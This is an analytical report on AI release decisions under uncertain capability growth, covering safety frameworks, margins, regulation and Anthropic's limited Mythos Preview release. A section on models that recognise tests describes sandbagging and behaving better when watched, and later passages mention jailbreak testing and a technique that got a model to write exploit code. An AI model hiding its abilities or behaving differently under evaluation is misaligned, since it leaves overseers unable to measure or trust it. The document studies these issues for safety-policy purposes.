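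Marchau and colleagues report a more practical worry from climate science, where some argue that if experts decline to give probabilities, non-experts will supply worse ones. A release committee that sees four growth rates side by side in a table may well treat them as equally likely without anyone deciding that they are.

The example also shows how little a Bayesian may need to know. Suppose the lab has promised customers a fixed date, which rules out the adaptive policy, and considers only the three slower rates. Compared with the 3-month hold, the 6-month hold saves 3 if rivals gain 0.5 or 1 point a month and costs an extra 18 if they gain 2. If *p* is the probability of the 2-point rate, the longer hold is better only when

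3(1 − *p*) > 18*p*,

so *p* must be below 1/7, or about 14 percent. The lab doesn't need a precise forecast, only a view on which side of 1/7 the probability lies. Two points a month is 24 a year, and METR found one developer probably moving faster than that. A lab whose nearest rival is Anthropic would have trouble defending a figure below 1/7.

### The reply from robust methods

Defenders of robust methods say that a policy can be best under one guess and very bad under others that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the main intuition behind RDM. An executive who gives the 2-point rate a 10 percent chance would choose the 6-month hold and expect it to reduce the loss by 0.9. If the right figure is 30 percent, the same choice raises the expected loss by 3.3. The published evidence doesn't show which figure is right, and a single best guess hides how much the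 result depends on it.

Mogensen and Thorstad object to this reply because robust methods favour policies that do well in "most" futures, and counting futures looks a lot like giving each one the same probability. The 3-month hold met the limit of 20 at three growth rates out of four. If the lab had also tested 2.5 and 3 points a month, the hold would have met the limit at three out of six. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible way out if planners count over rival sets of probabilities, since there may be no single correct set. They concede that this answer doesn't work for a count over growth rates, because rivals will in fact grow at some particular rate.

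Analysts therefore still need some probabilities, but not one for every growth rate. The adaptive policy's loss is 3 lower than the 3-month hold's at every rate except 2 points a month, where it is 6 higher. The adaptive policy has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of the 2-point rate is below one third. It doesn't matter how the remaining probability is divided among the other rates, including the 4-point rate, even though adding that rate reversed the worst-case choice.

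RDM analysts have long presented results this way. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 climate study in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with technology subsidies in 1,611 possible futures. They then mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that departs from standard assumptions. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Readers could use the map to find the better policy given their own probabilities. A lab could publish a similar map for its release decision without committing to a forecast.

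Anderson and Zachary suggest another compromise, ranking scenarios by likelihood without giving exact probabilities. Suppose the lab will say only that the 4-point rate is no more likely than the 2-point rate. It then looks for the policy with the smallest expected loss under the worst probabilities that fit this judgement. For both the 3-month hold and the adaptive policy, those probabilities are one half on each of the two fast rates. The expected loss is 23.6 for the hold and 25.1 for the adaptive policy, so this one modest judgement is enough to undo the effect of adding the extreme rate.

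### What regret and worst cases depend on

A policy's regret depends on the other policies available, so adding an option can change the choice even if nobody picks the new option. Suppose a large customer offers to help pay for the patching in return for exclusive access. The loss under this deal would be 8 at the two slower rates and 40 at the two faster ones. The deal's maximum regret is 25, so the lab turns it down. But the offer lowers the best available loss against slow rivals from 12 to 8. This raises the maximum regret of the 3-month hold to 7, while the adaptive policy's stays at 6, so the adaptive policy becomes the minimax-regret choice.

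Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Anderson and Zachary show that for any option that is the single best choice in some scenario, someone can design an extra option that makes it the minimax-regret choice. They worry that firms bidding for public infrastructure projects could exploit this. In an AI lab, a team that wanted a particular release date could get it by proposing such an option.

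The problem gets worse in decisions with several stages, because planners must decide whether opportunities they have already passed up still count toward regret, as *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) discusses. If the customer withdraws the offer after a month and the lab removes that option from the menu, the minimax-regret choice switches back to the 3-month hold, even though nobody has learned anything about rivals.

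Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason. A loss of 21 is over the limit of 20 whatever else the lab might have done. They add that a catastrophe is bad in itself, even when no available choice would have avoided it. At 4 points a month, the adaptive policy has zero regret but a loss of 29.25, so a lab that reported only the regret would be hiding a serious failure. Lempert and co-workers have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. That may be true of executives, but it is a poor reason for the people exposed to the attacks to accept the policy.

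Worst-case rules depend on the range of scenarios rather than the menu of options. Britain's electricity system operator used minimax regret across 19 scenarios to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for winter 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios determined the recommendation, 47.8 gigawatts, and that the other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. They conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on a few arbitrarily chosen scenarios.

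The same criticism applies to regret in the release example, where the result seemed stable partly because the lab had few policies to choose from. If the lab can choose any fixed hold of up to six months, and measures regret against the best such hold, minimax regret gives a hold of about 3.4 months on the three slower rates. Adding the 4-point rate cuts that to 2.5 months, a figure that depends only on the slowest and fastest rates. The earlier result stayed at three months because the options included no hold between zero and three months, or between three and six.

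### Changing the policy instead of the rule

A lab whose decision rules conflict can look for a better policy, which is the step after finding the failures in the RDM cycle. The adaptive policy does worse at 2 points a month because the lab starts to react only once a rival has caught up. If the lab instead starts when the nearest rival comes within 2 points, and still takes a month to release, the policy's losses become 12, 11, 15 and 26.25. No other policy in the example does better at any of the four growth rates, so it now satisfies all four rules. Its loss stays under the limit of 20 until rivals gain about 32 points a year.

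The improvement depends on the lab knowing how capable its rivals' best models are. If rivals keep those models in-house for a month, the lab responds a month later and its losses rise to 12, 12, 21 and 32.25, which are at least as high as the original adaptive policy's losses at every growth rate. A margin of 2 points is also smaller than the error in many capability scores, so some alarms would be false. The lab could react even earlier, with a margin of 3 or 4 points, but each extra point would make it release sooner than necessary when rivals turn out to be slow.

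## Company safety frameworks: thresholds, test intervals and safety margins

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are adaptive release policies in which the signpost is a test of what a model can do, the trigger is a capability threshold, and the planned change is a set of safeguards or a halt. Like the policies in the worked example, they depend on the lab noticing a change early enough to act on it. At least twelve companies had published such frameworks when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish the growth rates their schedules assume, although those rates determine whether a test comes in time.

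### From GPT-2 to fixed test intervals

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The smallest of the four versions came out in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI worked with outside researchers between stages but didn't announce in advance what finding would stop the next release. Other developers already added uncertainty. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

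According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's first framework, in September 2023, scheduled tests at least every three months and whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The framework also set a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, below each threshold. OpenAI (2023) planned a test at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed for one at every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning.

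When a test interval is measured in effective compute, tests come more often as progress speeds up, which doesn't happen with a calendar interval. Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an example of a baseline. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and the next test is three months later, the company then has 6.8 months left to add safeguards. At twice the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, because the gains multiply, and the buffer lasts 4.9 months. That leaves 1.9 months after the next test, a cut of almost three quarters in the time for adding safeguards.

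Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the calendar interval between tests to six months. It reasoned that testing every three months had pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Both points are fair, but the timing was unlucky, since Epoch AI dates the speedup in its capability index to April of that year.

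### How large a margin has to be

If capabilities grow by 14 points a year on the ECI, a model can gain 7 points between tests six months apart, or 14 points if growth is twice as fast. A policy of testing every six months therefore depends on an assumption about growth, even if it is unstated.

The margin is the distance between the score that makes a developer start work on new safeguards and the score at which the model becomes dangerous without them. Let *g* be growth in points a year, Δ the interval between tests and *s* the time needed to build and check the safeguards, both in years. In the worst case a model scores just below the alert level, gains *g*Δ points before the next test, and gains another *gs* while people build the safeguards. The test may also have put the model's score too low, by up to *e* points. The margin must then be at least

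*g*(Δ + *s*) + *e*.

The table assumes six months between tests, three months to build safeguards and an error of 3 points, which is roughly the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score.

| Growth (points a year) | Gain between tests | Gain while building safeguards | Allowance for error | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 28 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| 42 | 21 | 10.5 | 3 | 34.5 |

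A developer that has fixed its margin at 13.5 points can respond to faster growth by testing more often, until growth reaches about 42 points a year. At 28 points a year, it would have to test every six weeks. At 42, the model would gain 10.5 points during the three months of safeguard work, leaving only the allowance for error, so even continuous testing would barely be enough. If growth is faster than that, the developer has to build safeguards faster, build them in advance or slow its own progress.

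A wide margin also has drawbacks. If the developer prepares for 28 points a year and growth turns out to be 14, it starts building safeguards about 20 months before the model reaches the threshold. Some of that work will be obsolete by the time anyone needs it, and users may have faced unnecessary restrictions.

If capability growth accelerates, a safety margin that was large enough can become too small. Suppose growth starts at 14 points a year and the rate rises by 50 percent a year. Over the first nine months, a model gains 12.3 points, compared with 10.5 at a steady pace. That leaves 1.2 points of the 13.5-point margin instead of 3, so the margin is slightly too small. Over the nine months starting a year later, the model gains 18.4 points, which is more than the whole margin. A company therefore needs to regularly review the size of its margin as well as the model's score.

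The analysis so far treats danger as a point on a general index, an assumption that favors the method. An average can hide a jump in one dangerous skill, so a developer would need a separate growth rate for each kind of threshold.

### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, from July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

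| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tests for | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, evasion of oversight |
| When | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis of much more capable models | Before deploying any model that could plausibly reach a threshold | Before a model's first external deployment, and again after a material gain in capability |
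| Margin below the threshold | No figure | No figure | Alert thresholds, with no published figure |
| Planned change | Security, monitoring and alignment work; a delay in some competitive situations | Safeguards before deployment, and during development at the highest level | Security measures and safeguards, which Google must judge adequate before external deployment |

Google comes closest to the calculation above. It sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If this safety buffer seems too small for the rate of progress, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. That is the right rule, but "may" doesn't commit Google to following it, and without figures outsiders can't tell whether Google widened its buffer as growth sped up. Google can also move an alert threshold after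 a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This avoids false alarms, but it also lets a company under pressure to launch postpone the alert.

In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. These levels serve as earlier signposts and carry lighter safeguards. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed them but criticised the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement.

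OpenAI has two thresholds in each risk area, High and Critical. It combines automated tests that it can run often with slower investigations by experts. In its 2025 revision, it dropped its earlier promise to test at every doubling of effective compute and tied testing to deployments instead. The time between tests now depends on how often OpenAI releases something, so testing may keep pace with capability growth in a year of frequent launches but fall behind if the company keeps its best models in-house.

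Anthropic has changed its framework the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with goals for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research centre, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

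### Using the growth rate itself as a signpost

Anthropic's automated research threshold depends partly on how fast AI advances. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles. The company measures the doubling against the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it and the trend, if continued, seems likely to bring further acceleration.

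Under that last condition, a one-time increase from 14 points a year to a steady 28 might never meet the threshold, even though it nearly doubles the margin a six-month test interval requires. Anthropic confirmed in July 2026 that it wouldn't count steady or slowing progress, however much AI was contributing, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That is sensible to watch for, but the company needs a different signpost for when its tests have become too infrequent.

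OpenAI's equivalent threshold is much higher. One version of its Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress from one model generation to the next to be five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A company progressing at three times its earlier pace could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

Growth is also hard to measure promptly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's account changed in the documents for its stock market listing. On October 26, 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

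If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, as METR thought plausible, the determination came 118 days late, enough time for a gain of about 9 points at 28 points a year. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Still, the example shows that a safety margin can shrink by 9 points while careful people are still discussing the data.

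A threshold that counts as met once a company expects to reach it removes some of this delay, but it gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models and has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to attempt ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, examine its models for dangerous behaviour and improve its own testing of safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold and the public risk report on it omits important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not crossed the threshold, so the November announcement may not have triggered the review requirement.

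### When a test gives no clear answer

Tests often end without a clear yes or no, and what happens next depends on where the policy places the burden of proof. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so an unclear result favoured more safeguards. Under the current policy, the automated research threshold counts as met only if the company determines that it is, so an unclear result leaves things as they are. METR's view that a crossing was plausible would have been a serious obstacle to an affirmative case in 2024, but under the current policy it doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to do anything.

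The evidence is also getting harder to use. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, with models answering nearly everything correctly. A saturated test can show that a model has a minimum level of ability, but not how far it is from the next threshold. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Even if that conclusion was correct, a safety margin based on it would be little more than a guess.

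OpenAI took a more cautious approach to one unclear result. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. Treating "cannot rule out" as a trigger avoids waiting weeks or months for a definite answer. Google applies the same standard to its tracked level for evading oversight, which a model reaches when Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

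The drawback is false alarms. As models approach a threshold, "cannot rule out" will be true of nearly all of them, and a company that gets constant alarms may start to ignore them. But the period of doubt is shorter when growth is fast. A model 5 points below a threshold is about four months away from it at 14 points a year and two months away at 28, so a false alarm wastes less time when growth is faster.

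Safeguards need signposts as well, because the margin formula assumes that they work once built. According to the same commentary on the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what models answer), nearly twice the longest interval between its risk reports.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a useful signpost only if the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. A model that detects a test might perform below its ability when its capabilities are measured, or behave better than it does in ordinary use when its behaviour is measured. Anthropic cites this as one reason it can't guarantee that it will always be able to argue convincingly that its models won't commit sabotage.

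Suppose a model hides *d* points of its ability on tests. The safety margin must then grow by *d*, and testing more often doesn't help because every test contains the same error. If *d* is 5 and ability grows by 14 points a year, the developer's test results lag the model's real ability by about four months. *d* probably rises with capability, since stronger models should be better at noticing a test. Measured growth would then be slower than real growth, and a company that sized its margin from its own test results would make it too small, because it would both leave out *d* and underestimate growth.

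Adding index points to a safety margin cannot fix a behavioural test that the model recognises as a test. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's main disagreements with the report included a concern that awareness of testing had weakened the assessment of the model's alignment. METR still judged the risk to be low. At that level of ability, a developer can argue that a model is safe partly because of what it is unable to do. That argument weakens as models improve, and the behavioural evidence becomes less trustworthy at the same time.

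Google's tracked level is a reasonable early warning for this problem because it covers a model's ability to discover details of its own situation and get around basic oversight. If a model reaches this level, the developer knows that later tests may be unreliable. However, a sufficiently capable model could also recognise the test for this level.

Evidence is safer when it doesn't depend on a model performing at its full ability during a test. To assess automated research, Google may use information about how fast its own research is going, and METR used similar information at Anthropic. To appear weak, a model would have to do its daily work badly for months. But this evidence arrives late, as the dispute over July shows, so a developer has to choose between using fast tests that a model might manipulate and waiting for evidence that it probably can't.

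### Use inside the company before release

A test before public release comes too late for some risks. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and the model may have helped build its successor. A model that automates research affects capability growth mainly through internal use.

Google requires a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, but can skip it for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Small early releases are often a sensible precaution, as with Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, but under this exception the first outsiders might get a model before Google has finished checking how dangerous it is. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external use, reasoning that background checks and access controls deal with the risk from staff. It extends this requirement to high-risk internal use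 for models that can substantially speed up AI research or that reach the tracked level for evading oversight.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. At a growth rate of 28 points a year, 30 days adds only 2.3 points. However, the 30 days run from that determination, not from when staff start using the model. If Anthropic doesn't determine that a model poses these greater risks, it can leave the model out of its risk reports until release.

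OpenAI's framework covers some agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered this a clear improvement on the 2023 version, which said almost nothing about misaligned models. But it found the proposed safeguards inadequate and objected that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that they work.

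### What happens when a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed the clause to competitive pressure.

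A reasonable argument for the clause is that, as in the worked example, strict limits on one model do little against attackers who can get the same help from another.

But if rivals improve faster, they reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and under this clause OpenAI may then lower its requirements sooner. The margin formula calls for the opposite, more caution when growth is fast. Mistakes could also accumulate, because two companies that underrate each other's safeguards can each lower their own while sincerely believing that they are still the more careful one. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge changes publicly would help outsiders notice these reductions, though probably only after the first one.

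Google and Anthropic have related provisions that have drawn less attention. In its ordinary assessment of whether a release is acceptable, Google may consider whether similarly capable public models have weaker protections. Unlike OpenAI, it does not have to meet a list of conditions to do so. Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger others already pose, but if that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

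Anthropic has promised to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The faster competitors improve, the sooner that lead disappears. A 6-point lead lasts about five months against a rival gaining 14 points a year and about two and a half months against one gaining 28. If the safety work takes four months, the promised delay is long enough to finish it in the first case but not in the second. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

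### What governments require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the kind of planning described here. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

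Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Google's framework lists similar factors. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or which growth rates a company should test it against, so a company could comply by using a single optimistic forecast if it could justify that forecast.

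Under the code, companies must finish a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. They must also report on it to the EU's AI Office, but they don't need the office's approval to release the model. For their most capable models, they must normally update that report at least every six months. At METR's central estimate for Anthropic, capability could grow by 14 points between updates.

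American requirements are looser. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't require a growth forecast or a numerical margin, and it doesn't let the state block releases.

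Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to put a board committee in charge of oversight. These commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, set no safety margin or test interval. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits while allowing for very different rates of capability growth.

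Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit would cap *g* in the margin formula, so a developer could size its margin for a known maximum instead of guessing how fast its next model will improve.

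## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders and withheld it from the public. Researchers later modelled that decision mathematically and found that a pre-release to defenders was the better choice under nearly all the capability estimates they tried. Their analysis is much less reliable on how long the pre-release should last, because it leaves out the possibility that attackers could get the new capabilities from a rival developer.

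### From April to October

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, explained the decision. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, and wanted stronger safeguards before it released any model of that class. The announcement didn't say how fast capabilities were growing, but Anthropic expected similar ones to spread soon to other developers.

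Mint pointed out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain from appearing far ahead. That is a fair reason for doubt, but Google, a direct competitor in AI, joined the project anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| April 30 | 23 | By this date, a British government institute has found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already public, comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking |
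| June 2 | 56 | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more organisations |
| June 9 | 63 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with hacking requests blocked, and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | 66 | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both new models |
| July 1 | 85 | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| October 6 | 182 | Anthropic opens a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply for access |

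The public waited 63 days for a model of this class. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The hacking skills that had worried Anthropic in April were therefore still restricted in October, when Glasswing members moved into one of the new programme's tiers.

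Anthropic based its decision to release Fable 5 in June on the state of its safeguards, not on the number of flaws that defenders had patched. Outsiders had little warning. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A week later, the company called its new safeguards robust enough for a general release. A public bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though British government testers had made progress towards one.

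Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the two models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders who had just upgraded to Mythos 5. It found that weaker models could do the same things, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while foreign partners waited longer. A developer can therefore lose part of a planned head start to a decision it doesn't control.

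### What defenders fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

Patching went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. The company noted that it was still early in the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public, but acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

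By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws listed on Anthropic's public dashboard, about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026). The share in May was 14 percent, but that figure covered only serious flaws, and many of the later reports were recent.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to what each side counts. VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, counted only the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic also counts patches from maintainers who never answered its report. Both totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed quietly in their own products, so the real number is higher, but nobody outside the project can say by how much. The security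 expert Schneier complained about this lack of detail in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*.

Many of the reports were also of little use. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 didn't describe security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

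Based on the May figures, releasing the unrestricted model publicly on June 9 would have given attackers the same tool while most of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unfixed. Blocking hacking requests in Fable 5 avoided that for as long as the safeguards worked.

### A race between patching and exploiting

In July 2026, Christoph Landolt and three colleagues published *The Oracle's Gambit*, which treats the release decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it. The lab moves first and chooses a window *W*, the number of rounds for which only the defender has the new model. If *W* is 0, the release is public from the start. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both the defender and the attacker.

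Until the window closes, the defender has the new model's abilities and the attacker has those of the previous generation. Both work on the same security flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), and can then attack in every remaining round. After a patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from the patch.

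Each player attempts one step per round. The attempt succeeds with a probability κ that depends on the step and on the AI model, so a step takes 1/κ rounds on average. A round of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched does 1 unit of damage, and the damage falls as users install the patch. Working backwards from the last round, the researchers find the best strategy for each side and then the defender's welfare *u*(*W*), which is the negative of expected damage plus the cost of the defender's own actions. The lab picks the window that maximises

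*u*(*W*) − *cW*,

where *c* is what it costs to withhold the model for one more round.

The game lasts 48 rounds of seven days each, or about eleven months. Landolt and colleagues based the speed at which users install patches on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw, and assumed that coverage rises steadily to 100 percent over nine rounds. They set *c* at 0.05, so the lab loses as much from withholding the model for 20 weeks as from one week of unhindered attacks on one flaw.

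Nobody can observe κ directly, so they estimated it with a version of the Delphi method, which combines the judgements of a panel of experts. The language model GPT-5.1 played all five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The personas read benchmark results and the developers' documentation, and estimated the chance of success per round for five models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview.

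The panel's average estimates imply the times below for a single flaw when attacker and defender use the same model. These times don't account for the time attackers can save by studying the patch or the weeks users take to install it.

| Model on both sides | Attacker's average time to a working exploit (weeks) | Defender's average time to a shipped patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
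| o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Both sides get faster, but the attacker gains more and moves ahead because the panel thought newer models had improved more at attacking than at defending. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rises from 0.14 to 0.26, and the chance of writing a patch only from 0.24 to 0.31. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's larger gain to the defender's longer chain of steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the chain was just as long with GPT-4o, and the defender finished first there. A developer using the game for its next model would need separate growth rates for attack and defense skills.

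In the table, a pre-release puts the defender ahead again. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the average patch ships after 10.2 weeks and the average exploit is ready after 11.7.

### The recommended window

If the attacker and the defender get every model at the same time, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while defender welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. Holding the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 raises defender welfare to −9.47 and cuts the attack frequency to 0.26.

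For Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 rounds if there is one flaw to fix and 24 rounds, about 168 days, if there are two. The 24-round window improves welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release, out of the 3.75 available from the gap. The lab loses 1.2 from the delay. Counted from April 7, the two windows would have closed on June 30 and September 22, so Anthropic kept unrestricted hacking ability from the public for longer than either.

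The study's 150 random draws for each new model varied the capability estimates, with one flaw in play.

| New model (previous model) | Draws in which a pre-release is best | Median window in weeks (10th to 90th percentile) | Average reduction in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 (8 to 36) | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 (9 to 25) | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 (2 to 15) | 14% |
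| Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 (9 to 15) | 23% |

The choice of a pre-release holds up well under this perturbation, but how long it should last is less certain. For o4-mini, even a lab that trusted the method completely would still have to choose between two months and eight months.

The 95 percent is a share of draws, and the draws reflect how much five personas of one language model, GPT-5.1, disagreed. If GPT-5.1 overrates every model's skill at writing patches, all five personas probably share the error, and more draws won't reveal it. The old and new models' abilities are also drawn independently, and the estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap so much that the newer model comes out worse at writing exploits in about a third of draws, unless the researchers discarded those draws. This may partly explain why a pre-release wins least often for this pair.

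### What the researchers varied and what they fixed

| Treatment | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random | The success probabilities of the previous model and the new one, five for each |
| Swept over a range | The lab's cost of delay, the defender's cost per action |
| Tried at a few values | The number of flaws (one to three) |
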